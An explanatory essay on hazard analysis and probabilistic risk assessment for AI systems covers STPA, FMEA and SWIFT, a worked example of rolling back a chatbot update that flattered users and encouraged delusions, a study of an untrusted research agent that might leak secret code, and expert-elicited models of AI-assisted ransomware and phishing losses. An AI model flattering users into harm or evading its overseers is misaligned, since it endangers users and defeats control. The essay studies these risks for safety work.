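Developers of general-purpose models have no equivalent of miles and crashes to count, so they depend more on people thinking of what could go wrong. Engineers have several techniques to help people do this. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group takes each part of a system and combines its purpose with guidewords such as "no" or "less". For a chatbot's safety warning, these suggest that the warning might be missing or weak. In the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), which is quicker, a facilitator asks "what if?" questions about matters such as timing and amount. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), people list the ways each step of a process could fail, and score each failure for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. To make a fishbone diagram, people start from the harm and work backwards,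 asking "why?" under headings such as equipment, people and management. For example, an aircraft tyre might fail because the tyres didn't match, and they didn't match because someone had replaced an old one with a newer version.

FMEA also ranks the failures. According to the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, analysts multiply the three scores and deal with every failure above a cut-off. Multiplying the scores has the weakness that Kaplan and Garrick saw in "probability times consequence". On scales from 1 to 10, a rare fatal failure might score 1 × 10 × 3 = 30 and rank below a common nuisance that scores 6 × 2 × 3 = 36.

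In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed risk assessment techniques for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. They selected ten from more than 100 that they found in an international standard and in the practice of four industries. They strongly recommended taxonomies, the Delphi method and risk matrices (grids that rank risks by likelihood and consequence). They also recommended fishbone diagrams, which are simple and quick. They left out HAZOP and FMEA because these are hardware techniques and may be too simple for catastrophes with many interacting causes.

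They dropped SWIFT because fishbone diagrams do a similar job and give participants more freedom by not using set guidewords. This reason is doubtful if the aim is to find risks nobody has thought of, since a guideword can make people consider something they would have skipped. They also excluded techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, because no routine task at an AI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They said companies should reconsider that exclusion if staff came to oversee dangerous systems, which fairly describes OpenAI's position with Astra in 2026.

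The most elaborate method they chose was System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They gave it the weakest of their three grades, "encouraged", because it takes a long time to learn and apply. They suggested that companies start with a simpler method and use STPA for complex problems.

### How STPA works

Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When drivers took the cars onto ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the whole ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Checking each part for failures would have found none. ISO 21448 deals with similar problems in automated cars, and STPA extends the search for them to the people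 and organisations around a machine.

An analysis begins with *losses*, which are outcomes that stakeholders can't accept, such as deaths or leaked data. The analysts then identify *hazards*. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as two aircraft flying too close together, that will lead to a loss under worst-case external conditions. This definition is narrower than the one in the first section. A language model's tendency to produce false statements would count as a cause, and the hazard would be that users receive false medical reassurance. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than seven to ten hazards at first, because omissions are harder to notice in a long list.

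Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. A controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or a regulator. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong.

For every instruction in the diagram, the analysts then ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

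- the controller doesn't give the instruction
- the controller gives it when it is dangerous
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the controller stops too soon or continues too long

The answer has to include the context, since braking is correct after landing but dangerous during take-off. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". They may cover every way a given instruction can be unsafe, but analysts can still leave an instruction out of the diagram or overlook a context.

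Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to its causes. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule or received a bad instruction from elsewhere. It may also have a wrong picture of the situation because feedback is false, late, missing or misread. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's wheels lock in a skid just after landing. The sensor correctly reports that the wheels aren't turning, but the braking computer therefore treats the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. A correct instruction may also fail to take effect.

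This last step depends the most on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly because beginners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. STPA doesn't assign probabilities at any stage. Analysts keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail.

### A worked example: withdrawing a faulty update

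Suppose a company releases a chatbot update that makes the model agree with users' delusions and encourage reckless plans, much as OpenAI did in April 2025. The company can restore the previous version, and its analysts want to know how that decision could go wrong.

They choose two losses to prevent: a user comes to serious harm, and strangers obtain users' private conversations. The matching hazards are that the chatbot encourages dangerous beliefs or acts, and that it exposes conversations. The simplified control structure has three controllers.

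| Controller | What it directs | Instructions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | The release team | Rules and priorities for withdrawing updates | Weekly usage figures |
| Release team | The company's servers | Release or withdraw an update | Users' ratings, error counts, testers' comments |
| User | The chatbot | Questions and requests | The chatbot's replies |

The user belongs in the diagram because they also make decisions, and some of their feedback comes from the faulty chatbot. If a person is wondering whether to stop taking a medicine and the chatbot calls it a brave idea, they then understand their own situation less accurately.

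The analysts then go through the four possibilities for the instruction "withdraw the update".

| Possibility | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The team doesn't give the instruction | The update stays in use while the chatbot is encouraging delusions | Dangerous encouragement |
| The team gives it when it is dangerous | The team restores a version with a security flaw that the update had fixed | Exposed conversations |
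| Wrong time or order | The team acts a week after the harmful replies began | Dangerous encouragement |
| Wrong duration | The team stops when a tenth of the servers still run the update | Dangerous encouragement |

Removing a bad update can also do harm, which people in a hurry may forget. OpenAI didn't rush its rollback, because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

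The next step is to identify the causes. The table lists reasons the update might stay in use while it is doing harm, each with a requirement that would address it.

| Type of cause | Why the update stays in use | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading feedback | Users enjoy the flattery, so ratings rise | Use at least one measure that doesn't depend on users' approval |
| Missing feedback | Nobody follows individual users for more than one conversation | Follow a group of volunteers for several months |
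| Misread feedback | Testers say the model feels wrong, but the team trusts the ratings more | Answer every tester's objection in writing |
| Bad rule | The team may withdraw an update only if ratings fall | Accept other evidence of harm |
| Bad instruction | Managers want to keep the update until after a product launch | Let the team act without their approval |
| Instruction has no effect | The old version can't read memories that the new one saved | Rehearse a withdrawal before each release |

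The ratings mislead the team much as the locked wheel misleads the braking computer. The ratings are accurate, but the fault raises them, so collecting more would only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion.

STPA doesn't show which requirement is the most urgent, so the analysts need some arithmetic as well. Suppose the chatbot has 5 million conversations a day and the update turns one in 10,000 of them harmful, or 500 a day. The team takes three days to notice, one day to decide and one day to replace the old version steadily across all servers. The total is

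500 × (3 + 1 + ½) = 2,250 harmful conversations

Halving the replacement time would prevent 125 of these. Noticing the problem after one day would prevent 1,000, so improving feedback should come first.

The six causes concern what the company measures, who can overrule whom, and whether the old version still works. None of them is an ability of the model, so a list of dangerous model abilities wouldn't have revealed them. A chatbot needs very little skill to praise a bad plan. OpenAI's capability thresholds don't cover such matters, although its wider release process could.

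But the analysts had to name the hazard of dangerous encouragement before they could look for its causes. If they had listed only exposed conversations, they could have followed every step correctly and still missed the problem. Such an example is also easy to construct after reading OpenAI's account, so it illustrates the method but does not show that a team using it in early 2025 would have foreseen the episode. A taxonomy such as the MIT repository can help analysts choose hazards, and STPA can then supply the scenarios that the repository lacks.

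### STPA and frontier AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA into a guideline for AI systems and found that it could reveal sources of harm in both development and operation. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a frontier AI scenario in which a company uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent, and wants to prevent it from leaking secret code. Other researchers had already sketched a *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for this scenario.

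Mylius found causes that the sketch had not stated explicitly. Some were technical, such as having no check that a safety command had worked. Others were human or organisational. For example, staff might detect a problem but delay shutting the agent down because of pressure to finish research, or they might lack the authority to overrule the research managers.

These findings are plausible, and testing the agent's abilities would not have produced the organisational ones. They are weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods. The safety case was not meant to be exhaustive, so adding to it was fairly easy. Mylius had no second team using another technique for comparison, and accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also took the 18 hazards from an earlier analysis, worked through only one of them, and relied on a published description of an imaginary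 company. He recommends a trial inside a real company, in which one or two people would compare the results with those of existing methods and record the cost.

Ziosi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers and researchers still made comparatively little use of hazard analysis and system safety engineering for frontier AI. The effort required may be one reason. Mylius's best figure for it comes from a pilot study of service reliability at Google, published in 2021. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a small effort for a company of Google's size, but five months is a long time given how often AI models change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a five-month analysis of one version would have been out of date before it was finished.

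Mylius replies that companies can reuse much of an analysis. This is convincing for the parts about the organisation, because the list of people who can withdraw an update changes less often than the model does. It is less convincing when an update gives the model new tools or a longer memory, because these add new instructions and feedback to the diagram.

### Dobbe's criticism of AI safety

Roel Dobbe, who researches system safety at Delft University of Technology, criticizes the field more broadly in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The paper responds to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and argues that the report confuses safety with the reliability of a model.

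Safety depends on the whole system, including its users and the organisation that runs it, and not only on how reliable each component is. An accurate facial recognition system can be dangerous because it helps people who want to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can use them safely because they receive new measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes. The report's glossary had no entry for "AI system", and its entry for "system" covered models and components such as interfaces and content filters but left out the people.

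Dobbe also objects that the report described risks without considering how complete its list was or how the risks were chosen. The 2026 edition at least states a criterion for choosing them.

The criticism that reliability does not guarantee safety is sound, and the sycophantic update supports it. Even a model that never crashed and gave every user the agreeable answer they wanted could do harm. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that nobody can say what safety requires of a model without knowing where people will use it. This argument is less persuasive for dangers that depend mainly on the model. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, its developer knows enough not to release it for download, even without knowing who would download it.

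Dobbe could answer that the relevant system also includes the firms that sell DNA and the laboratories that sell equipment. But an AI company can't direct those firms, and Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over. After a developer releases a model that anyone can download, very little remains inside that boundary. Tests of the model's abilities are then among the few kinds of useful evidence the developer can still get.

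### How much these methods catch

Leveson and Thomas, who invented STPA, write that in every comparison with older methods it found all the causes those methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Koessler and Schuett report that its advantage is still contested. STPA may find different causes and miss some that the older methods would catch.

Experiments on the older methods give some idea of how much a single analysis can miss. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared SWIFT with a version of FMEA for healthcare. They studied a London service in which pharmacists monitor patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A different group applied each method, and each group consisted of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups worked on the same day, with the same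 facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks.

| | SWIFT | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Full match in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The disagreement extended to the most important risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these 12 had a full match in the SWIFT list, and seven, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match at all.

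The overlap between two lists can also be used to estimate how many risks both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish appear in the next. If the FMEA group found about a third of the risks on the SWIFT list, it probably found about a third of all the risks. Counting each partial match as half a match, the two lists share about 23 risks, so the total is roughly

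N ≈ (61 × 72) / 23 ≈ 191

Potts and colleagues used a slightly corrected formula and estimated a total of 190 risks. The two groups together found about 110 different risks (61 + 72 − 23), which leaves about 80 that neither found.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that the groups worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. The groups shared facilitators and a diagram, and both would tend to notice the obvious risks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The researchers may also have missed some matches because the groups used different words, which would make the total too high. When two of the researchers first compared the lists separately, they agreed only moderately on which risks matched.

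Other sources show some of what the two lists omitted. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but both lists barely covered it. Neither group mentioned hygiene, safe handling of needles, or differences between the electronic record and the patient's paper copy. The FMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment as a general issue, but set it aside because it didn't fit the method's structure. The group kept only a narrower entry about new doses.

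The diagram was partly to blame, because it covered only the tasks the service directly controlled, while the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. STPA could have the same weakness. An analyst who put family doctors outside the system boundary might never ask what the clinic hears from them, even though STPA diagrams include feedback, which might otherwise prompt the question. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by leaving out users' families and therapists, who may notice a user's growing dependence on the chatbot long before the company does.

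The participants had little idea how much they had missed. Nine of the ten said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. A company's confidence in its own analysis is therefore poor evidence that the analysis is complete.

SWIFT found risks much faster than FMEA. Its five participants spent 10 hours in total and found about six risks an hour, while the FMEA group spent 27.5 hours, excluding lunch, and found between two and three an hour. The comparison is a little unfair to FMEA, because that group also rated the risks and considered their causes. Still, a company with 30 hours of staff time would probably find more risks by running several short sessions with different people than one long session.

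Having different people analyze a process may matter as much as using different methods. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two teams applied FMEA to the same process. Few risks appeared on both lists, and the teams disagreed about how severe those were. Yet in the review of radiation therapy, 49 of 62 studies used only one method.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models could greatly reduce the work that extra analyses require. Mylius argues that STPA suits these models because it divides the analysis into small, documented tasks that a person can check afterwards. For instance, a model could go through every instruction in a diagram and propose unsafe actions for all four categories. Mylius did not test this, and cites a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, which concluded that people should treat language models' contributions to safety arguments as experimental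 until research shows they are valid.

Models have improved greatly since then, but the tasks in METR's time-horizon tests mostly concern software. Success at them doesn't show that a model would notice a missing family doctor in a diagram of a clinic. A fair test could repeat the warfarin experiment with a model as one of the groups and compare all the lists with incidents that the model could not have read about. It would also have to count the hours people spent checking the model's suggestions. A model can easily list a thousand risks, and if 950 are trivial, a tired reviewer may overlook some of the other 50.

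Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for a second group, because both runs come from the same training and may overlook the same risks. Suppose each run lists 200 risks and the lists share 180. The formula then estimates a total of 200 × 200 / 180, or about 222. The two lists together contain 220, so almost nothing would appear to be missing, even if both runs had overlooked many of the same risks. The estimate would be more reliable if the second list came from people who know the service, or at least from a model that another company had trained on different data.

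## Probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear reactors to AI-assisted cyberattacks

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) helps a company decide which hazards to deal with first by estimating how likely they are, which STPA doesn't do. Analysts divide a possible disaster into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. If they know enough about the smaller events, they can estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. Nuclear engineers can draw on records of how often pumps and valves fail. Analysts of AI have no comparable records, so they have had to change the method.

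### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. American power reactors had not run long enough to show how often one might melt down, so a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, calculated the chance by analyzing the parts of two real plants. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

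An *event tree* runs forwards from a first mishap. Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. The tree then branches at each safety system. The emergency cooling either works or fails, and if it fails, the building around the reactor either holds in the radioactive material or leaks. If the cooling fails 0.35 per cent of the time and the building then leaks one time in ten, the yearly probability of a release is

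0.001 × 0.0035 × 0.1 = 0.00000035

or about one in 2.9 million.

A *fault tree* runs backwards from a failure to its causes, and could supply the figure of 0.35 per cent. Say the emergency cooling has one power supply and two pumps, either of which is enough. It fails if both pumps fail or if the power fails. If each pump fails 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time. If the power fails 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance that the cooling fails is

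1 − (1 − 0.0025) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.35%

This calculation depends heavily on the pumps failing independently. A mechanic who misreads the manual may adjust both wrongly. If that happens 1 per cent of the time, the cooling fails in about 1.35 per cent of cases, nearly four times as often as calculated.

Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites, which made the result sound far more certain than it was.

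In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's trees, but couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low and thought it greatly understated their uncertainty. The group accepted that no tree can include everything, and argued that analysts should instead show with reasonable assurance that the omissions contribute little to the risk. This standard is fairer than requiring completeness but still hard to meet, because people can't easily judge how much something they haven't thought of contributes. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

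Two months later, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. Their instruments also suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. About half of the core melted, though little radioactive material escaped.

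Regulators at the time worried most about a sudden break in the largest pipe, but the study had found that smaller leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. Three Mile Island was in effect a small leak that people made worse. However, the study's trees dealt mainly with equipment failures and with tasks that people forget or do wrong. They barely covered trained operators who turn down a working safety system because they misunderstand what the reactor is doing. The two plants in the study also came from other manufacturers, so the trees didn't describe Three Mile Island's design. Engineers would still have learned more from the study by using it to look for weak points than by remembering only its figure of one in 20,000.

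### Finding hazards without failure rates

An analyst can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can assess a neural network this way, because its decision rules are opaque and change whenever developers retrain it. They compare the problem to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They keep PRA's chains of cause and effect, but change how analysts find hazards and express likelihood.

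The search starts from a taxonomy of the system's *aspects*: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances, and the areas of life it could affect. Analysts go through the taxonomy in three ways.

Analysts look for bottlenecks, meaning single aspects whose absence prevents a harm. Suppose a laboratory has an AI agent that knows how to make a toxic gas but can't buy the ingredients. A purchasing account would remove that bottleneck. Analysts also examine how aspects interact. Skill at writing emails and access to the staff directory are each fairly harmless in a laboratory, but an agent with both could impersonate the director. They consider incompetence as well as competence, because an agent that is good at chemistry could help a poisoner, and one that is bad at it could tell a student to mix two chemicals that explode.

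Analysts then trace each pathway forwards, much as in an event tree, and backwards, much as in a fault tree. They might start from the purchasing account and find that it could lead to an order that nobody checks, then a theft, then an injury. Working back from the injury, they might find that the thief needed only the agent's inventory of the storeroom, so withholding the purchasing account would not have prevented the harm.

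For likelihood and severity, the framework uses broad bands that can span a factor of ten or more, with written reasons for each choice. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the analysts put the first term between 10 and 100 per cent, and each of the other two between 1 and 10 per cent, the result lies between one in 100,000 and one in 100. A regulator that accepts a risk of one in 10,000 couldn't tell from this range whether the system passes. Still, the width fairly reflects how little anyone knows, and even ranges this wide can separate a serious risk from a remote one. The formula suits misuse better than accidents. A sycophantic chatbot can harm a user without anybody misusing it, so analysts would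 need a different chain of events for such cases.

The taxonomy makes analysts consider hazards that nobody currently talks about, which tests for a few well-known dangers don't. But it can't identify a hazard that arises from an aspect nobody has listed. For dangers that no one can foresee, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin in the estimates, a looser version of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. The practical drawback is the number of scenarios. Murray and colleagues call it "potentially overwhelming" and prefer to work out a few scenarios in detail.

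### An attack as a chain of steps

Researchers often write scenarios in one project and estimate numbers in another, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Murray and colleagues combine the two. For deliberate attacks, they multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Each scenario is thus one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, with the first three factors giving its likelihood and the fourth its consequence.

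Suppose 100 attackers each try to extort money from companies twice a year. They have to enter the network, take over an administrator's account and encrypt the files. They manage these steps 50, 40 and 20 per cent of the time, and each successful attack costs $1 million. The expected loss in a year is

100 × 2 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) × $1 million = $8 million

If an AI tool doubles the success rate for encryption to 40 per cent, the loss doubles to $16 million. Doubling any other factor would have the same effect, but some factors can increase more than others. Attackers already enter the network half the time, so a better tool can at most double that rate, whereas the encryption rate could rise fivefold from its original level. A tool that helps with the step where attackers usually fail could therefore increase the loss the most.

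The calculation assumes that an attacker who succeeds at one step is no more likely than other attackers to succeed at the next. In practice, skill helps at every step. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled.

| | Enter the network | Take over an account | Encrypt the files | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80% | 70% | 35% | 19.6% |
| Unskilled | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 20% | 9.85% |

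The average success rate for each step is the same as before, but the expected loss is now higher, at $19.7 million, because four out of five attackers who enter the network are skilled. As a group, those who enter therefore do better than average at the later steps. To calculate the loss correctly by multiplying success rates, an analyst needs the rate at each step among attackers who completed the earlier steps. Here those rates are 50, 58 and 34 per cent.

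Murray and colleagues ask experts for rates of this kind. But published statistics often describe attackers in general, so an expert who relies on them may give the lower figures without noticing.

### Ransomware before AI

Rao and colleagues studied incidents up to January 2025, and very few of them were cyberattacks, but AI's role in cyberattacks has since grown. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025 that Anthropic investigated. In one, a criminal with little technical skill used a coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

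*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied probabilistic risk assessment to AI-assisted cyberattacks in six steps.

| Step | What it involved |
|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Nine combinations of attacker, target and type of attack |
| Build a model of each | The four factors, with success split into the stages of an attack |
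| Estimate the baseline | The yearly loss if AI gave attackers no real help |
| Choose indicators | Two sets of hacking tasks for AI |
| Estimate AI's effect | Experts' judgement of how each factor changes with AI's ability |
| Combine the estimates | A simulation that carries the uncertainty through to the total |

The researchers started from categories that allow hundreds of combinations. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped those that seemed unrealistic, closely resembled others, or left AI little room to help. This keeps the work manageable but gives less attention to new kinds of attack. The methodology paper justifies this by arguing that entirely new kinds will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

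The most detailed scenario involves gangs of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs break in through software that the victim hasn't updated, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

| Factor, without AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
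| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

The ransom figures are averages that include victims who refuse to pay. Multiplying the most likely success rates of the separate stages gives 6.4 per cent, so the baseline is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This figure depends on many guesses. To count the gangs, the researchers started from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who attack companies with software that larger groups supply. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 80 of those attacked companies of the right size, that 32 both stole and encrypted data, and that ten broke in through outdated software.

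The number of attacks is even less certain. Records from one large ransomware operation suggest three to six successful attacks per affiliate per year. The researchers define an affiliate as a whole gang, but at one point they apply a figure of about 3.5 to each member. The ten gangs would make 350 successful attacks and cause $280 million in damage if the figure applies to each member, but only 35 attacks and $28 million if it applies to each gang. The published estimate of 128 successful attacks lies between the two and may be about right, but the records aren't enough to confirm it.

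### Estimating what AI adds

To connect AI's abilities with these factors, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or repair. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five levels from each set. They then asked experts to suppose a given task was the hardest an AI system could complete, and to estimate each factor for attackers with that system.

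Nine of the 43 security experts approached agreed to take part. They answered separately, discussed their reasons with a facilitator, and answered again. Each had to make 50 estimates, with a range and an explanation for each one. According to the methodology paper, the work can take up to a month, part-time, for a single scenario.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the people with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five characters such as a malware analyst and a security researcher. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

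The next task was to turn each range into a curve. For probabilities, the researchers used Beta distributions, which cover values from 0 to 1 and can lean either way. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they used a stretched version called PERT. If its lowest value is *a*, its most likely value *m* and its highest value *b*, its average is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the minimum and maximum number of gangs were 1 and 40, the average would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5, above the most likely value of 10. Multiplying the most likely values, as in the baseline above, can therefore understate the expected loss.

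The last step was a *Monte Carlo simulation*. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the loss. After 100,000 rounds, the results show how likely each size of loss is, given what the experts believe. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates gave these yearly losses.

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
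|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve every task tested | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first row spans a factor of almost 200. It shows that the loss could be very large, but it is hardly precise enough to set an insurance premium.

Even this range may be too narrow, because errors in the estimates can also be correlated. In the example of the 100 attackers, suppose each of the three success rates is equally likely to be half its estimate or one and a half times its estimate. If the errors are independent, the expected loss stays at $8 million, and there is a one in eight chance that all three rates are high and the loss reaches $27 million. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the loss is equally likely to be $1 million or $27 million, and the expected loss rises to $14 million.

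Errors are likely to be correlated, since an AI model that writes good malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Drawing every factor from the same expert preserves some of this correlation, because an expert who worries about AI's help with one stage may also worry about its help with the others. But Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their factors as independent. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and experts would struggle to estimate a correlation for each pair.

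### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it, and it increased the most for phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors accounted for most of the change across the scenarios, so a company that looked only at whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss part of the risk.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states, the expected loss fell. The reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But at least part of the apparent fall comes from the method. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average of a lopsided distribution even if the attack itself has not changed.

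In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attempts were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The human experts weren't always careful, and one gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without it. But the simulated experts have a weakness that more careful prompting won't remove, because they are language models judging the danger of language models. Participants in the 2026 workshop worried about this circularity, particularly if future models recognise what the questions are for.

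The benchmarks are also a poor match for some parts of an attack. To estimate how AI affects ransom negotiations, the researchers used Cybench, partly because it contains cryptography puzzles, though they acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this purpose. They also assumed that attackers can get around a model's safeguards, and left out any new defences. Both choices raise the estimates, but other gaps lower them. For example, the experts estimated average damage, and may have given too little weight to rare disasters. If one successful attack in 1,000 caused a $1 billion loss, that alone would add $1 million to the average damage, more than the entire $0.8 million baseline.

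Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. That advice seems right for the totals, but the finding that AI helps attackers in several ways at once is more credible because it doesn't depend on any single estimate.

### A network for setting thresholds

In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues instead start by asking at what point the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks becomes intolerable. They reviewed the thresholds that companies have published and found that many rest on capability tests or narrow scenarios. Several include phrases such as "meaningful uplift" with no amount specified. The AI company Magic is more specific, and mentions a tenfold fall in the cost to an expert of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, such as the automated takeover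 of a well-protected corporate network.

Jackson and colleagues propose to estimate the risk with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and every effect has a probability for each combination of its causes. Their network represents the wider situation, including defences, whereas Murray and colleagues use such networks mainly to combine the steps of one attack. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, where AI can write convincing messages tailored to the victim but can also help to block them.

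A network lets analysts revise many estimates at once when new evidence arrives. Suppose they think there is a 30 per cent chance that criminals widely use AI to automate phishing. If so, reported losses have a 60 per cent chance of jumping this year, and otherwise a 20 per cent chance. The losses do jump. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of widespread use becomes

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 56%

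and every estimate that depends on it changes too. A regulator could decide in advance which probability would lead to an audit or a pause in deployment.

A Bayesian network that includes defenders is better suited to setting a threshold than a model that ignores them, because a strong AI capability may pose a tolerable risk where defences are good. But the network needs probabilities for every combination of an effect's causes, and three yes-or-no causes have eight combinations, while ten have 1,024. Its arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers adapting to a new filter and the filter's makers adapting in turn, though that contest may determine how much damage AI does.

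### Whether anyone can check the models

The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers of the most capable models, but Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what that is. The experts at their 2026 workshop identified several obstacles, and the most basic is validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the disasters that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them.

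Researchers can check some parts of the risk model. They could, for example, randomly give half of a group of novices access to an AI model, ask everyone to break into a test network, and compare their success rates with those in the risk model. They can also vary each estimate to see how much the total changes. If doubling the number of gangs hardly changes the total, an error in that number matters little. But this second check tests only how the risk model responds to different estimates, and a model whose total stays stable can still be wrong.

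The indicators also become less useful as AI systems improve. In October 2025, the reference systems had completed about 55 per cent of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5 per cent of those in BountyBench. Ten months later, OpenAI judged that its model Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so the scenario in which AI solves every task is probably now the more relevant of the two. Once several systems solve every task, the risk model assigns them all the same risk, even if one is far more capable than the rest. Researchers then need harder tasks and new expert estimates.

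The baseline for measuring AI's effect is also disappearing. Murray and colleagues could use figures from the years before most criminals had useful AI, but once every gang uses it, nobody will be able to observe what gangs achieve without it. Trials with recruited volunteers can supply some of the missing data, but volunteers aren't experienced criminals, and no researcher can run a realistic trial of espionage by a leading state.

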